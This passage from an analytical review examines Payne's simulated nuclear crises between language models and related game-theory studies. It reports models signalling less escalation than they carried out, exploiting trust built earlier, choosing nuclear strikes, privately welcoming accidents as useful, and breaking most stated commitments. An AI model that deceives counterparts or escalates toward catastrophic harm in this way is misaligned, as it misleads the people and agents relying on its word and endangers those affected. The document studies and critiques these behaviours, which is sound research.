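| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's match rate depended heavily on the level of its action.

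| Level of Claude's action | Matched signal | Went further | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 70% | 3% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Payne thinks Claude built up trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. In one game, Claude signalled that it would deploy tactical nuclear weapons (175) but threatened to destroy cities (850).

Part of this contrast may come from how Payne measured it. A model that announced formal protests (3) and then sent troops across the border (50) would count as keeping its word, but between 175 and 950 even a difference of one step counts as a mismatch. Payne also seems to have sorted the turns by Claude's actions rather than its announcements. Actions near the top of the list are more likely to exceed what was announced, because few options lie above them.

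Even if the pattern is real, it differs from what the theory of threats predicts. A threatener wants its target to expect the harm. Claude announced less than it went on to do, so its signals could not deter its opponents with the prospect of its later moves. It gained ground by surprise, which the scoring rewards.

The signals also came too late to influence the other side's decisions until the next turn. Payne at one point describes them as a channel of communication within each turn, but in his detailed account, neither side sees the other's signal until the turn is over.

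### How they answered threats

Opponents de-escalated in the next turn after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level (125 or above). Payne reports that they did so after 18% of actual nuclear strikes (450 or above), although a table in his appendix shows 4 cases out of 28, or 14%. He concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents.

Payne doesn't report how often models de-escalated after a conventional move, so the figures are hard to interpret. They also exclude every action that ended the game, including some of the most effective strikes, because there was no next turn to observe.

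Payne separately analyzed 285 conditional threats, such as a promise to retaliate if the other side advanced. Opponents de-escalated after 77 of them (27%). GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out, while Claude made 34 and followed through more reliably. Opponents wrote that GPT-5.2's threats were hollow, but they still de-escalated in the following turn after 27% of them, compared with 29% of Claude's.

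People may respond to nuclear threats differently from the models. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat can be more credible if an automated system backs it, because humans then have less control over whether to carry it out. The Soviet "Dead Hand" follows the same logic. The models in Payne's game had no such system to back their threats.

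No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they took was returning all forces to their original positions, which they chose 45 times (6.9% of choices). Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on an earlier study of language models in war games, told Politico that it was "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation", as Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* reported.

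At least some of this has a simpler explanation. Under Payne's rules, a side that concedes while its opponent advances loses ground. In several scenarios, the prompt also says that backing down would make allies defect or invite challenges around the world. A model that acted on these warnings would seldom treat even a symbolic concession as a way out of the crisis.

### The price of a reputation for restraint

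In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, crossing the threshold of nuclear use in only 17% of games. Its opponents detected this pattern and assessed that they could escalate safely. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its no-deadline games against other models, even when it had the stronger nuclear force.

The worked example shows why restraint can encourage opponents to apply pressure. A country that is certain its opponent will give way accepts a risk of 1/11, nearly twice the risk accepted by a country that thinks its opponent is as likely to stand firm as to give way. GPT-5.2 showed that it would give way, which made it reasonable for others to take more risks against it.

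Its behaviour changed completely when the game had a deadline.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude's wins | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini's wins | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's games with nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2's highest action in a game (median) | 175 | 900 |

In a contest over mineral deposits, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that the alternative to a nuclear strike was "certain strategic defeat", used a tactical nuclear weapon, and won.

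GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint worked in its favour in one 12-turn game. Claude led by 3.98 points going into turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not followed through, which Claude took as a sign that its opponent's resolve was weakening. Claude expected a nuclear test at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities, which gained it enough ground to win outright.

In another game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had often announced stronger action than it took. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of nuclear strikes (725). Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation, although he leaves open whether GPT-5.2 intended it. GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour misled Gemini. GPT-5.2 did signal 725 on that final turn, but Gemini couldn't have seen the signal in time.

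GPT-5.2 won these games because its opponents misjudged it, but its willingness to use nuclear weapons did not deter them. If Claude and Gemini had known what it would do at the deadline, they would have had reason to settle for less or strike first. An agent whose restraint depends on circumstances that others don't understand can provoke a conflict that a more predictable agent would have avoided.

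The deadlines may not have caused the change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, including one in which the enemy was about to strike and one in which it planned to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. He reports that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike story when the simulation didn't enforce a deadline, which suggests that the deadline mattered, but he gives no figures. The models also knew that the other games would stop after 40 turns, so those games weren't entirely open-ended.

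### When both sides believe each other

Classical deterrence theory suggests that two sides should be careful if they believe each other's threats. Payne's three games between copies of the same model don't show a consistent effect.

| Game | How credible each side seemed | First nuclear action | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
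| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Payne emphasizes the first game, in which two credible opponents escalated quickly instead of backing down. One copy was losing by 3.95 points on turn 5 but won by the full 5 points on turn 7, when it threatened to destroy cities and the other copy targeted only its opponent's forces. But the two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

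The difference may come from what each side was credible about. A reputation for keeping one's word makes both threats and peaceful signals more believable. There was only one game for each model, each with a different scenario, so the results can't show whether high credibility tends to speed up or slow down a conflict.

### Chosen wars and accidental wars

All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the tournament. Only Gemini chose it, on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents, after choosing a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a series of strikes (725) in the other. Claude threatened cities in most of its games but never went further.

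Payne notes the role of accidents several times, but he also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to go as far as strategic nuclear war. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to that description and adds that both games ended immediately, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to respond to what had happened. Press coverage also confused accidents with choices. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrote that the models chose actions beyond what their own reasoning supported in 86% of games. That figure is actually the share of games in which the simulation produced at least one random accident.

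Choosing 725 or 950 still risked all-out war. At 950, any accident leads to all-out war, so the risk is between 5% and 15%. With the payoffs in the worked example, even a country that was sure of winning if no accident occurred should refuse a risk above 9%. GPT-5.2 described its choice of 725 as "controlled" and limited to military targets, which suggests it gave little weight to the chance of losing control.

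No model told its opponent that any of the 46 accidents was unintended, even though the prompts raised the possibility. Some wrote privately that an accident might help by making them look reckless. Their opponents usually treated accidents as deliberate. The shared risk Schelling described encourages both sides to back away only if they understand that they may lose control of events. A model that mistakes an accident for a deliberate act overestimates its opponent's determination and may escalate in response.

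### A simpler game with more repetitions

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) simulated a much simpler conflict many more times. In each period, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent are attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing, which is the same order as in a prisoner's dilemma.

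Chupilkin tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini, with copies of a single model playing each game. Each model played four versions of the game 20 times each, for a total of 320 games. The basic version had two agents who didn't know how many periods there would be. The other versions added a third agent, told the agents there would be exactly ten periods, or let them send each other non-binding public messages.

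| Version | Games that ended in war | Agents that attacked | Wars that began in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 65% | 49% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 62% | 59 of 65 |
| Ten periods, announced | 100% | 83% | 60 of 80 |
| Public messages | 42.5% | 26% | 33 of 34 |

Adding a third agent raised the share of games that ended in war by 16.3 percentage points. Some increase would be likely even if each agent behaved as before, because one attacker is enough to start a war. But the share of agents that attacked also rose, from 49% to 62%. Facing two possible attackers seems to have made each agent more willing to strike first.

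Every game with a known end led to war. This fits backward induction, which some of the models worked through explicitly, and it supports Payne's suspicion that deadlines matter. The effect was clearest with Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic version, but all 20 of its games ended in war once it knew there were ten periods.

The effect of the messages is more puzzling. The drop from 65% to 42.5% can't be due to reassurance from the other side, because an agent could read the other's messages only from the second period on, and almost all the wars began in the first. Perhaps the agents chose peace more often because they knew they could talk later, or because they had to write a public statement while deciding what to do.

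Some of the messages proposed rules. One copy of GPT-5 promised never to attack without announcing it one period in advance, which would have removed the fear of a surprise attack. The promise resembles the waiting period in the boomerang protocol, except that nothing enforced the promise.

Chupilkin presents the experiment mainly as a demonstration of a method and doesn't claim that states would behave the same way. The experiment also can't show much about threats, because the first attack ends the game and nobody could carry out a threat to retaliate.

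### How much depends on the prompt

Payne's results fit the earlier finding in Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), which reported that all five models in a simulated conflict showed some form of escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), however, describes a war game between two nuclear powers with a border dispute in which the AI players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The lack of war surprised League and Dawson, who then raised the stakes, in part by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They argue that nobody yet knows what makes AI players escalate.

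Models that use nuclear weapons in some of Payne's scenarios may simply be doing what their prompts recommend. The prompt for the first-strike scenario says that hesitation means annihilation and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Another scenario's prompt tells the leader to consider all options because the regime is about to fall.

The prompts also assign each leader a personality. State Beta's leader is unpredictable, cunning and fond of dramatic gestures, with a high tolerance for risk. Payne calls Gemini "the Madman" partly because it described unpredictability as a tool, but Claude used similar language when it played Beta. He also says the models' judgements of each other emerged naturally, citing GPT-5.2's description of Gemini as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. However, State Alpha's briefing describes Beta's leader in nearly the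 same words.

Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. This is a good reason to think that the models really differ, but the roles and stories could still have made all of them more aggressive.

Prompts can push models towards cooperation too. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), copies of Gemini bid for shares of a resource. When they were prompted to maximize their immediate profit, they bid against each other as selfish players would. When the prompt included an explanation that everyone would gain from lower bids, and advice to punish anyone who took advantage, they reached nearly the best joint result. The same model can therefore look competitive or cooperative depending on its operator's instructions.

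All of Payne's games were also in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) asks whether another language, with different cultural associations in the training data, might make models more restrained.

Even without these problems, 21 games are too few for firm conclusions, as Payne acknowledges. GPT-5.2's record without deadlines comes from four games against other models. Some of Payne's figures also conflict. For example, he quotes Gemini on turn 16 of its game against itself, but his table lists that game as lasting nine turns. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the study had not yet gone through peer review. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

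### Can the models bind themselves?

The leaders in Payne's simulated crises could say one thing and do another. Doing so risked their reputation, but they had no way to remove an option or attach a penalty to backing down, and neither did the agents in Chupilkin's games. Both experiments show how models behave when they have to predict each other, which is part of a commitment race, but without a way to bind themselves, the models could not race to commit first.

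Other studies confirm that a language model's promise is a poor substitute for a binding commitment. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), models stated commitments in repeated games and often broke them, at rates that varied widely. A GPT model broke 97% of its commitments on average in the diner's dilemma, where people who split a restaurant bill are tempted to order the expensive meal. In a game about contributing to a public good, the same model broke 97% of its commitments in the first round but only 5% in the tenth. A rival could have learned little from watching the model in one game about whether it would keep its commitments in another.

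*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tests models in six games, each played once. Each agent publicly announces an action and then privately chooses one, with no penalty for choosing differently. The researchers wrote the announcements, so the experiment measures whether a model will keep a promise that someone else made in its name. They suggest that a model that breaks such promises would probably break its own.

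Some tests do include binding commitments. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), some prompts tell the model that the other party has signed a legal agreement to act in a certain way and will face significant penalties for breaking it. These prompts can show how a model responds to another party's commitment, but the model can't make its own. *M3-BENCH* (2026) comes closer to allowing this, with a two-player repeated game that includes a deposit contract and a penalty for breaking it. Researchers look for threats in a separate bargaining game. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's work, language models wrote programs that bound them for ten rounds at a time, but both sides had to submit a program, so they never had to decide whether committing was worth the risk.

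No published experiment appears to let each of two language models bind itself before learning whether the other has. The game of Chicken would suit such an experiment. Researchers could test whether models commit more or less often than the 19% calculated earlier, and whether they become more cautious if news of a commitment takes longer to arrive.
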